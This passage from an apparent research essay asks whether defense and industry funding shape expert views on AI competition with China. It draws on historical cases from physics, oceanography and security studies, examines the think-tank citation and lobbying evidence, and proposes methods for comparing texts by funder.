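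These percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defense agency. It was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex, and it also paid for most of the large particle accelerators. The figures are therefore better evidence of who paid for physics than of what the money was for.

Forman argued that military money changed the content of physics as well as its size. He wrote that military needs and secrecy drew physicists in quantum electronics, solid-state physics and laser research away from studying the laws of nature and toward building devices. The physicists believed they were choosing their own problems, but Forman thought they had only "the illusion of autonomy". Wang quotes this phrase in *The politics of big science in the Cold War* when comparing Forman with his main opponent, Daniel Kevles.

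In his reply, *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles accepted that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957. He pointed out that physics flourished under them, including particle physics as well as the branches closest to weapons. Kevles saw diversification in what Forman considered a diversion, and according to Wang he believed that most physicists welcomed it, especially after the Korean War began. He also objected to the idea that anyone could "distort" physics, arguing that physics is whatever physicists do and that historians study what happened, not what might have happened.

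Forman and Kevles disagreed less about the facts than about the missing comparison. To show that the military redirected physics, Forman needed to know what physicists would have studied without it. Defense-related agencies provided 98 percent of the money, so there was hardly any other American physics to look at. Kevles was right about that, but his objection, applied strictly, would prevent historians from ever saying that a funder had influenced a field, even if they had a letter in which the funder told a scientist to change topics.

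Later work supports each of them in part. Physics Today's *Cold war science* describes research by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that nonlinear optics grew out of the hope, in the early 1960s, of shooting down missiles with lasers. If he is right, a military goal created a field of physics. On the other side, *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that Forman's supporters cite most. These physicists worked on military devices while also pursuing fundamental problems. This makes it harder to claim that work on devices crowded out everything else, although the physicists might have divided their time differently with another sponsor.

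Wang's account of Stanford's two-mile accelerator shows how misleading dates can be. Stanford physicists had built four electron accelerators with money from the Office of Naval Research, and Robert Hofstadter used one of them for his Nobel Prize-winning work. In April 1957 the group asked the government for a two-mile-long machine, then priced at $78 million, and gave little reason beyond its value to physics. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In May 1959 President Eisenhower announced he would ask Congress for $100 million to build the accelerator, as a demonstration of American determination to excel in science.

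The physicists had wanted the same machine before Sputnik, which mainly changed the government's reasons for paying for it. Someone who started the history in 1959 would wrongly conclude that competition with the Soviets had set the physicists' agenda. The physicists also privately preferred the Navy as a sponsor to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, because the Navy gave universities more freedom. Whether a funder was military or civilian was a poor guide to how much control it exercised.

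Plasma physics offers a better test because its funding slowed and then recovered. Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, compares the 1960s, when the American nuclear fusion power program had technical setbacks and sluggish budgets, with the 1970s, when it boomed. Plasmas, or ionized gases, also matter in astrophysics, space science and industry. In the 1970s, plasma physicists took a narrower view of what counted as basic research in their field, and the dominance of fusion tended to weaken other work on plasmas. A steady trend in the science would not easily explain a change that followed the budget.

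The sponsor in this case mainly wanted energy, so this is evidence about funders with a mission and only partly about the military. Promising new fusion machines also appeared around 1970, which gave physicists their own reason to return to the subject. Weisel partly agrees with the historian Roger Geiger, who thinks the interests of scientists and their patrons mostly coincided in the early Cold War, but adds that historians still have to trace how a patron changes a field, even when its members are happy with the arrangement.

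### What the Navy wanted to know about the ocean

In 1940 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had eleven scientists, and its first expedition depended on a grant of $10,000. Submarine warfare then made the deep sea important to the Navy. In *Science on a Mission*, her 2021 history of the field, Naomi Oreskes argues that the Navy's money both enabled and constrained what oceanographers learned.

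Much of the oceanography that military funding enabled was important. Sonar depends on how sound travels through water, which depends on temperature, so the Navy cared about the thermocline, the zone where warm surface water gives way to cold deep water. While trying to explain the thermocline, oceanographers worked out how differences in density and the Earth's rotation drive currents in the deep ocean. The Navy also needed maps of the seafloor for navigation. It had no interest in why the ridges and trenches were there, but according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*, the maps helped scientists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

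Oceanographers learned much less about marine life. In 1965 the biologist Frederick Aldrich proposed looking for giant squid with Alvin, a research submersible that the Navy had funded. Sea life was not a Navy priority, and the proposal was rejected. Japanese scientists took the first underwater photographs of a live giant squid in 2004. The neglect of the whole subject for decades is stronger evidence of the Navy's influence than this one rejection, which proves little because every funder turns down good ideas and Aldrich might not have found any squid.

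In a review also titled *Science on a Mission*, like the book, Watkins and Ohnesorge point out that this neglect was convenient because, with so little marine biology, hardly anyone studied the harm the Navy's technology might do to animals. When oceanographers later proposed sending sound across whole oceans to measure global warming, public pressure forced them to investigate the effects on marine mammals first, and they had little earlier research to draw on. This is the closest parallel in oceanography to the critics' fears about AI. Experts with Pentagon money might know a great deal about Chinese systems but very little about the harm American military AI could do at home. The parallel is weaker where AI experts can turn to foundations or companies for funding, an option most oceanographers lacked.

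Accounts differ on what happened when the Navy's role shrank. According to Science News, the arrival of other funding agencies made it possible to discover hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seafloor that support dense communities of animals. Watkins and Ohnesorge instead list the vents among the discoveries that came out of research for the Navy's purposes. Both could be partly right, because the scientists who found life at the vents relied on a submersible that the Navy had paid for. Equipment and training remain after a grant ends, so a field may keep moving in the funder's direction for years.

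Oreskes also gives a reason to distrust scientists' memories. Many oceanographers said they had "painted their projects blue", meaning they had presented ordinary research as useful to the Navy. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge, she argues that they more often "painted their projects white" later by playing down their military motives. Some may have deceived themselves, and some shared the Navy's anticommunism and took its priorities for granted. If she is right, interviews with funded AI experts could understate the influence of money even when nobody is afraid to speak.

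Not all the evidence supports her. An oceanographer who worked at Woods Hole, the leading East Coast institution, recalled finding a Navy document in the early 1970s that explained the military relevance of his group's research. The group's proposals had included none of this explanation. Officials at the Office of Naval Research had made it up so that they could fund what the scientists wanted to do.

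Letters and disputes from the time are probably a better guide than either side's recollections. In an episode known as the Palace Revolt, some Woods Hole scientists protested that the Navy had too much influence over the institution's priorities. In 1959 the institution's director, Paul Fye, told the National Science Foundation that Navy support had been generous and, in physical oceanography, had come without restrictions on specific research. But he said expeditions depended on ships that also served military projects, and this had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". Fye was asking the foundation for money, so he had a motive to complain about the Navy, but his account is plausible because it describes an ordinary constraint, shared ships, and doesn't accuse anyone of giving orders.

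### Who paid for university security studies

Research on war and arms control at American universities is closer to AI policy than oceanography is, and its funding has changed several times. In the early Cold War, the Central Intelligence Agency secretly funded academic work, mostly at Princeton and Yale. Anyone relying on public records from those years would have misdated the money's arrival or missed it.

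Private foundations took the lead in the 1970s. In 1973 the Ford Foundation, whose president, McGeorge Bundy, had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, gave Harvard $3 million and Cornell $400,000 to train experts in arms control. The chemist Franklin Long had founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, and its first project was a study of civilian casualties from American bombing in Indochina. Ford's money let the program grow, but its members had already chosen their subject. This looks like a selection effect, although a former government adviser later described an influence effect, mistakenly recalling that such grants had created the new centers.

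The MacArthur Foundation joined in 1984 and gave $133 million to 655 institutions and individuals in seven years. Some of the physicists it supported became prominent critics of President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ford moved its money to domestic issues and MacArthur broadened its program to include migration and the environment. Research on nuclear arms control became less urgent just as its funding fell, so the drop in funding alone can't explain a decline in the work.

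In 2015 Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked the MacArthur Foundation to support the next stage of their project on nuclear disarmament, and the staff told them to change the focus to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". This episode is easier to interpret than the earlier ones because the funder asked for a different question. Since that funder was a private foundation, foundation-funded AI researchers may not be a neutral comparison group for Pentagon-funded ones.

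The Pentagon returned openly to university social science in 2008 with the Minerva Research Initiative. Minerva usually spent $15 million to $20 million a year, and up to $46.8 million in 2024. This was trivial for the Pentagon but a lot for social scientists, and some assistant professors had a million dollars for a single project. Critics, many of them anthropologists, expected it to distort researchers' priorities. But the industrialists Charles and David Koch, who were skeptical of military intervention, also funded the field. Their foundations spent about $25 million on university security centers between 2015 and 2019, so hawkish and dovish research could both have grown in those years.

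The political scientist Jason Lyall used a Minerva grant and declassified records to study American airstrikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. He found that insurgents attacked more often, and killed more people, in and around the places that had been bombed, which was an awkward conclusion for the Air Force. After one briefing, some of his listeners noticed that the insurgents' responses were predictable enough to help with targeting. They offered him newer data if he would run his analysis in close to real time, but he declined. The Pentagon also controlled the data he needed. After WikiLeaks published secret American documents in 2010, his permission to use declassified records was frozen for almost a year, until the Air Force office that sponsored his grant intervened. Lyall's case suggests that a funder can leave a scholar free to reach unwelcome conclusions while keeping considerable power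 over whether he can do the work.

### The cuts of 2025

In March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was ending its social science research, including Minerva. It canceled 91 studies, including some on climate change, migration and social trends, and expected to save $30 million in the first year. It said it would focus on battlefield technologies.

The same month, Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close its Office of Net Assessment and produce a plan to rebuild it around the department's priorities. The small office had commissioned studies of long-term military competition since 1973. In July the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a conference for officials and experts, and then suspended participation in think-tank events generally while it reviewed them.

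These decisions don't fit a simple version of the critics' theory. If the Pentagon mainly used research money to buy warnings about China, it had little reason to close an office that had paid for many studies of China's military. Domestic politics explains the closure better. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, had accused the office for years of wasting money, and the new administration distrusted much of the foreign-policy establishment. Experts lost access to officials through the withdrawal from think-tank events, but their employers did not necessarily lose any money.

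Universities also kept receiving defense money for technology policy. A technology policy institute at Cornell has attracted about $3 million from the Defense Department to study how well semiconductor supply chains would survive disruption. A scholar who lost a grant to study climate and conflict could see that technology policy was still being funded.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of what Minerva researchers studied before and after the cuts. New grant applications, conference papers and job moves would show a change sooner than journal articles, because many articles published in 2026 would report work that began before the grants ended. Anyone making the comparison would also have to distinguish scholars who changed their minds from those who could no longer afford fieldwork.

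### The Australian Strategic Policy Institute

The Australian government founded the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in 2001 and still gives it core funding through the Defence Department. ASPI has also received money from the US State Department, other foreign governments and defense contractors. Its best-known work on AI is a technology tracker that ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research papers. China ranked first in 37 of 44 technologies in March 2023 and in 57 of 64 in August 2024.

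ASPI's funding from the Australian and US governments then became less certain. In December 2024 the Australian government published Peter Varghese's review of its spending on strategic policy research. Varghese, a former head of the foreign ministry, recommended that the government stop paying for ASPI's Washington office and have more say in the priorities of the research it funds. ASPI's leaders saw this as a threat to their independence. Early in 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign assistance, and ASPI reportedly had to halt some of its work on China.

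When ASPI updated its tracker in December 2025, China led in 66 of 74 technologies, or 89 percent, the same share as in 2024. This is weak evidence that American money had no influence, because ASPI applies a fixed counting rule that would give the same result whoever paid. Funders could still have influenced ASPI's decision to build such a tracker, its choice of technologies, or its use of paper counts to judge which country is ahead. The work that stopped is more informative. It suggests that the American grants affected how much ASPI could publish about China, whether or not they affected what its staff believed.

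Even a clear change of tone at ASPI would be hard to interpret. The Australian government that commissioned the review had also been repairing its relations with Beijing. If ASPI now published fewer warnings about China, the cause could be the money, the improved relations or new staff.

### When "safety" became "security"

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the end of 2023. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it ran jointly with the Home Office.

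The institute's work changed less than its name did, so a word count would exaggerate its turn toward security. Its founding plan already covered dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. In May 2024 it published results on models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, their hacking skills, their ability to act on their own and the ease of getting around their safeguards. After the renaming, the institute continued this work and expanded its research on misalignment. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

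Domestic harms fared worse. The institute had reported examples of biased output from AI models in early 2024, but the government now said that bias was no longer a focus. The institute's researchers still studied some social questions, and later published a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions. On this evidence, the switch to security made discrimination a lower priority but left misalignment at least as high a priority as before, whereas the critics' claim implies that both would fall together.

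The American institute changed direction more clearly. Late in 2024 it had worked with its British counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American models and were more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. The evaluation is closer to the competition framing than anything the British institute produced. However, DeepSeek had startled the American technology industry in January 2025, so the institute might have tested the company's models even if it had kept its old name.

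Both institutes belong to civilian departments, so neither case tests the effect of defense money.

### Separating the money from the politics

One new administration made almost all the changes in the United States in 2025. It cut Minerva, renamed the safety institute and told agencies to speed up AI adoption. It also changed what civilian funders would support. Staff at the National Science Foundation searched thousands of active grants for words such as "biases" and "equity". If American academics publish less about discriminatory AI in the next few years, that search could be the reason, and a researcher who looked only at Pentagon budgets would miss it.

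A comparison group helps with this problem. Suppose that 50 percent of an institute's AI papers dealt with China before it won a Pentagon contract, and 70 percent did afterward. The increase of 20 points looks like the effect of the contract. But if the share at similar institutes without Pentagon money rose from 45 to 60 percent over the same years, politics and events could account for 15 of those points, leaving 5 for the contract:

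(70 − 50) − (60 − 45) = 5

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the contract, which is doubtful if the Pentagon chose an institute that was already turning its attention to China. Researchers can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the two groups moved together in the years before the contract.

The end of Minerva allows a better test than most grants do because the Pentagon cut a whole portfolio of research at once, so scholars didn't lose money because of their individual opinions about AI. A study could compare them with scholars on similar topics whose foundation grants continued through the same political upheaval. If the former Minerva researchers then wrote less about foreign adversaries and the others didn't, the loss of Pentagon money would be a likely cause. The hardest part would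 be finding enough former Minerva researchers who work on AI.

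## Published work: do funded organizations write differently about AI and China?

Think tanks want people to read their reports, so published work is much easier to collect than grant records or private opinions. Reports also reach Congress and the press, though they don't show what their authors privately think or chose not to write. A researcher can sort reports by who funds the publisher and compare how they describe AI and China. Nobody seems to have compared AI reports this way. The best-known attempt in a related field concerns American weapons for Ukraine.

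### Who newspapers quoted on arms for Ukraine

In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, Freeman (2023) examined the funding of 33 American think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking of foreign policy institutes. He checked their donors against a list of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors and also counted money from the Pentagon itself. Of the 27 think tanks whose donors he could identify, 21 had defense funding, including all of the top ten.

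He then searched The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from March 2022 through January 2023. He counted articles that named one of the think tanks, mentioned Ukraine at least twice and contained a term such as "weapons" or "tanks". Of the 1,247 mentions, 1,064 (85 percent) were of defense-funded think tanks, 147 (12 percent) were of think tanks without defense money, and 36 were of think tanks with unknown donors. Freeman concluded that the newspapers were more than seven times as likely to cite a think tank with defense money as one without it.

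That figure overstates how selective the newspapers were. Defense-funded think tanks outnumbered the others 21 to 6, so they would have received 3.5 times as many mentions even if journalists had cited every think tank equally often. Defense-funded think tanks averaged about 51 mentions each and unfunded ones about 25, a ratio of two to one. Even this ratio depends heavily on Human Rights Watch, which accounts for 118 of the 147 mentions in the unfunded group, while the other five averaged six each.

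Coding defense funding as yes or no also affects the result. The Carnegie Endowment counts as defense-funded, though it gets less than 1 percent of its funding from defense contractors. Moving Carnegie alone to the other group would reduce the ratio from more than seven to less than four.

Freeman also examined the ten latest Ukraine publications from each of the top-ranked think tanks and the last ten press mentions of the five most cited. Think tanks with substantial defense funding often called for more weapons and sometimes dismissed diplomacy. Those with little or none wrote more about Russian politics or war crimes. He supports this with quotations, but doesn't report how many publications took each position. At least four of the pieces he quotes appeared in March or April 2023, although his sample was supposed to end in February.

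The comparison group is also weak. Freeman classified all of the top ten as defense-funded, so much of the contrast depends on two organizations he put in that category, Carnegie and the Center for American Progress, whose only defense-industry donor was Microsoft. The contrast also depends partly on Human Rights Watch, which he concedes is unusual because it works only on human rights. Critics would expect Carnegie's restraint if the amount of defense money matters, but one or two think tanks can't establish a pattern.

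Freeman claims only a correlation. He writes that his findings don't show that funding led any scholar to take a position they would otherwise have rejected.

A likely alternative explanation is that prominent think tanks attract both donors and journalists. Contractors want their names associated with well-known institutions, and reporters on deadline call places with large staffs, press offices and retired generals. Freeman's data fit this explanation. All of the top ten think tanks had defense money, compared with 11 of the 17 lower-ranked ones with known donors. Specialization could have a similar effect, since a reporter writing about artillery shells needs someone who studies them, and contractors fund such people.

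To separate the effect of prominence from that of funding, a researcher could compare think tanks with similar budgets and numbers of military analysts. A researcher could also count how often the same newspapers cite the same think tanks on a subject that contractors don't care about, such as Ukrainian refugees. If CSIS and the Atlantic Council, which tied for first with 157 mentions each, also led on refugees, defense money would be a poor explanation for their lead on weapons.

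### A government commission and its private successor

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a public body that Congress created in 2018, made an influential early statement of the competition framing in AI policy. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, and a former deputy secretary of defense.

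The commission's 2021 final report put competition with China first. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the commissioners predicted that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it didn't act. They also warned that "delaying AI adoption will push all of the risk onto the next generation". Secretary Hegseth made a similar argument five years later. According to Transformer, the commissioners' main recommendations included more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

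The final report also has chapters on testing AI systems and protecting civil liberties, so the commissioners didn't ignore other risks. But several of them worked for companies that stood to gain if the Pentagon bought more commercial AI. This gave them a conflict of interest whether or not they had received research grants.

The commission closed on October 1, 2021. That month Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led its staff, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project. The AI Now Institute points out that the new organization had the same leaders and stated goals as the commission but private funding, and Responsible Statecraft says that Schmidt provided money. Its founders modeled it on a 1956 Rockefeller project on how America should handle the Cold War. In 2022 the organization warned that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest.

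The commission had government funding and its successor had private funding, but the message stayed the same. This is some evidence that the message didn't depend on the funder. However, the same people led both organizations, so we can't tell what a different team would have written with Schmidt's support. A study that sorted documents by funder would put the two organizations in different groups despite their shared leadership.

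### The AI Now Institute's argument

The AI Now Institute argues that the story of an AI race with China benefits both technology companies and the defense establishment. In its account, companies say that Chinese rivals face no comparable restrictions and that any rule that slows an American firm therefore helps China. Officials who want better military technology then have a reason to protect and subsidize the same firms.

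Some of its best evidence concerns antitrust law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobbying group for large technology companies published a paper on the national-security problems with several antitrust bills. Twelve former senior security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to.

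In the letter, people with security credentials and a financial connection to the issue put competition with China ahead of a domestic concern, much as critics of national-security funding describe. But the financial connection was to technology companies, so checking the signatories only for Pentagon or contractor money could have missed it.

AI Now found the same argument in debates over privacy. In 2022 an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce objected that a proposed federal privacy law could hold American companies back in a global race with China. AI Now replied that China had been adopting its own data-protection laws and had taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its largest technology companies. In a later report, AI Now puts more weight on subsidies, arguing that merging economic and national-security goals wins American AI firms patronage from their own government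 and possibly from others.

AI Now makes a good case that companies use the race story and profit from it. It offers less evidence about defense money. In its examples, security officials lend their authority to the companies or spend public money on their products, but AI Now doesn't show that a Pentagon grant led any expert to adopt the story.

The defense establishment may also believe the "AI cold war" framing. He and Heeks reviewed the academic and policy literature on it and concluded that it comes largely from securitization, meaning that officials and commentators treat AI as a security matter because of its military uses. Critics in that literature add that the framing promotes the interests of technology firms and defense contractors. Both can be true, since companies can profit from security fears they didn't create.

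### Companies that pay for the race message

A rival explanation is that commercial interest is enough to account for the race story without national-security funding. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu makes a large part of this case in the Transformer investigation, which draws on a then-forthcoming paper Liu wrote with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, one of whom edits Transformer.

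Companies have invoked competition with China to oppose rules that had little to do with defense. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements, according to Responsible Statecraft.

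In 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's response and found that the company invoked China in every policy proposal, including a request to loosen copyright limits on training data. Google's language was milder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the company as saying that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a "global AI competition."

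Companies have also used the same framing to support opposite policies on export controls. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, wants tighter controls on the chips those developers can buy. Each company recommends what suits its business, although Anthropic's leaders may also believe that Chinese access to chips is dangerous. Pentagon funding wouldn't easily explain their disagreement.

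Companies can also influence the security agencies. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official eventually decided that the claim was just a sales pitch.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often stressed competition between countries and linked unrestricted AI development to American values. Several senators then made the same connection, though they may have already believed it before hearing the witnesses.

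*Correction: the second sentence of the paragraph above names the study twice and should read: "A study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 found that industry witnesses often stressed competition between countries and linked unrestricted AI development to American values."*

Defense contractors make it harder to separate commercial interest from national-security funding. Executives at Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both companies won large contracts. After China published a national AI plan in 2017, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. This is a clear case of a contractor paying for an article that framed AI as a competition, but it doesn't show whether the money changed what anyone at CSIS thought. Booz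 Allen's motive could also have been ordinary marketing.

### The influencer campaign

People in the AI industry paid most directly for the race message. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs (political groups that can raise unlimited donations), had launched. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In October, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described a planned offshoot, Build American AI, that would run ads favoring federal over state regulation.

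In April 2026 a marketing agency began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI on behalf of Build American AI. *The Influence Machine*, which cites Taylor Lorenz's reporting for WIRED, describes sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, including one that ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted women with left-leaning audiences, and viewers would not have learned who was paying. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* also credits WIRED.

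A company's connection to these donors does not show that it paid for the videos. According to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*, OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they had given nothing to either group. None of these accounts identifies a defense agency as a funder.

The campaign shows that money can spread the competition framing without changing anyone's mind, since an influencer only has to read the script. That tells us little about experts, who have reputations to protect and usually write their own conclusions. Commercial interest can explain why a company buys advertisements about China, but not why an analyst with nothing to sell ranks China as the greatest danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* attributes "much" of the lobbying to the technology industry, so some may come from other sources.

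### Defense-funded work that doesn't fit the claim

Some experts at defense-funded think tanks have published work that contradicts the competition framing. In 2021 Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites as a challenge to the arms-race story. Scharre argued that military spending on AI didn't amount to an arms race, and that believing in one could tempt countries to cut corners on safety testing. CNAS depends more on contractor money than CSIS or the Atlantic Council does, so a simple version of the critics' theory would make it an unlikely publisher of this view.

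Freeman quotes an article by RAND researcher Jim Mitre as an example of defense-funded support for military aid to Ukraine. A 2025 RAND paper that Mitre co-wrote lists five security problems that artificial general intelligence could create, including AI that acts with its own agency. However, RAND also receives foundation support, so its publication of the paper doesn't show that the Pentagon funded this warning about loss of control.

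Reports on biological and chemical weapons are weaker counterexamples. CNAS published one on AI and biological risks in 2024, and RAND published one on AI and both kinds of weapons in 2025. Both cover dangers other than losing a race, but they deal mainly with the risk that hostile people will misuse AI, which a national-security funder would also want to prevent.

A paper from Austria shows why the particular funder matters. *The Great AI Game: The Race That Isn't One* (Späth, 2026) questions the idea of an AI race, in a publication produced with the Austrian defense ministry. Austria is a small, neutral country with no prospect of winning an AI race against the United States or China, so its ministry has little reason to promote one. The paper is a counterexample to the idea that defense-funded work always uses the competition framing, but not to the narrower claim that work funded by American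 defense money does.

Other publications can't be classified. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between superpowers, and notes the lack of progress toward arms control. He treats the race as a danger. Freeman couldn't identify Hoover's donors, so the paper isn't evidence for or against the critics' view.

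These examples refute only the claim that defense-funded experts always promote competition with China. Suppose 60 of 100 defense-funded papers and 40 of 100 other papers used the competition framing. The difference would be large, yet someone could still list 40 defense-funded papers that didn't use that framing.

### Three publications compared

Comparing a few reports by hand has the same weakness. In March 2026, Brookings, which Freeman classifies as defense-funded, published a commentary by Kyle Chan that disputes that the United States and China are in a single race. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while American companies spend heavily on data centers to pursue artificial general intelligence.

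Transformer, whose main funder is a foundation, quotes Chan to support its argument that the race story is overstated. Its main concern is that the story prevents the United States and China from cooperating against misuse and loss of control. The AI Now Institute, the critic in this comparison, is more concerned about the power and public support the story gives American companies.

All three reject the competition framing but differ mainly in the harm they emphasize. AI Now gives the most attention to corporate power at home. Critics might notice that Brookings, the defense-funded think tank, does not, but one commentary about Chinese industry can't show how Brookings ranks domestic harms.

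Choosing different publications would reverse the impression. If the CSIS article with Booz Allen replaced Chan's commentary, and the Special Competitive Studies Project's 2022 report replaced the Transformer article, both the defense-funded and the privately funded examples would promote the competition framing. Only a selection rule set before anyone reads the documents can prevent this.

### How to compare texts by funder

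No systematic analysis of AI policy documents by funder seems to exist. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) offers a method that researchers could adapt. It compares government policies and bills with descriptions of topics such as export controls, military applications and civil rights. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors, *a* and *b*, measures how closely they align:

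similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Scores are multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction. A proposal to enforce export controls on AI chips scored 66.87 for export controls and 49.84 for protecting critical infrastructure. The order makes sense, but 49.84 is high for a topic that the proposal hardly concerns. Researchers should therefore compare scores with one another rather than treat a score of 50 for infrastructure as proof that half the document is about it.

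Similarity also measures a text's subject better than its position, so a paper that attacks export controls may score as high as one that defends them. Word counts have the same problem. Transformer's article criticizing the race story mentions China far more than 30 times, so a simple count would make it look at least as focused on the contest as OpenAI's submission.

A better study would have people read the documents. It could take every AI publication from a fixed list of think tanks over several years, then remove the names of authors, publishers and funders. Two readers would independently record which risk each document puts first, whether it treats the race as a contest to win or a danger to reduce, and what it recommends. Some agreement between them would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

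kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agreed on 85 percent of documents and chance alone would produce 60 percent agreement, kappa would be about 0.63, which is usually considered respectable. A language model could then classify the remaining documents, provided researchers checked its answers against a sample that people had read.

Recording the funding would be harder. CSIS told Freeman that it names a report's funders when the project has dedicated money, but not when general support pays for it. Its 2023 study of depleted American weapons stocks therefore didn't mention the think tank's contractor donors, and a researcher who relied on acknowledgments would classify the study as unfunded. It would be better to record both the project's sponsor and the share of the think tank's budget that comes from defense sources. This would also avoid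 treating Carnegie like CNAS.

Comparing papers by the same author under different sponsors would reduce the problem that funders choose people who already agree with them. Researchers would also have to decide whether to compare papers on the same topic. Suppose 80 of 100 Pentagon-funded papers are about Chinese military AI and 20 are about the reliability of AI systems, while the numbers are reversed for foundation-funded papers. In both groups, 90 percent of the papers on Chinese military AI put adversaries first, and 10 percent of the papers on reliability do. Overall, 74 percent of the Pentagon-funded papers would put adversaries first, compared with 26 percent of the foundation-funded papers, but a comparison within each topic would show no difference.

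Overall, 74 percent of the Pentagon-funded papers and 26 percent of the foundation-funded ones would put adversaries first, a gap of 48 points. Among papers on the same topic, the gap would be zero. A researcher who reported only the overall gap might accuse writers of slanting their conclusions when they had just answered their sponsors' questions. The same-topic comparison alone would lead the researcher to conclude that funding makes no difference, even if the Pentagon had chosen the topics.

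## Case histories: philanthropy and security-focused AI policy

Comparing Pentagon-funded papers with foundation-funded ones isolates the effect of Pentagon money only if the foundations have no preference of their own. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has one. Its staff worry that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Since 2019 it has given more than $140 million to two institutions that advise the government on security, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND.

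### Counterweight, translation and convergence

A foundation can counterbalance security sponsors by funding work they don't, such as research on how AI systems might escape control. In that case, foundation-funded studies should rank misalignment and accidents higher than Pentagon-funded studies from the same institution do, and should seldom present AI as a geopolitical contest. There should also be less of this work if the foundation stops funding it. Comparing the two sets of studies would then overstate the Pentagon's influence, because part of the difference would come from the foundation.

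Translation means the foundation pays for the same work, but its grantees describe it in terms that security officials already use. For example, they would present a test of whether an AI model deceives its operators as a way to protect America's lead. The titles and briefings would be about China even though the recommendations were still about accidents. Officials might remember the rivalry and forget the accidents, in which case the foundation would strengthen the competition framing without believing in it.

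Under convergence, the foundation's staff believe that whoever leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage. They would choose grants that help the United States stay ahead, and both their stated reasons and their grantees' recommendations would reflect that aim. Comparing experts by funder might then show no difference, even if both funders were pushing experts in the same direction.

A foundation can pursue one of these aims and get a different result. Its grant pages are evidence of the aim, but evidence of the result comes from publications and policies.

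### Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

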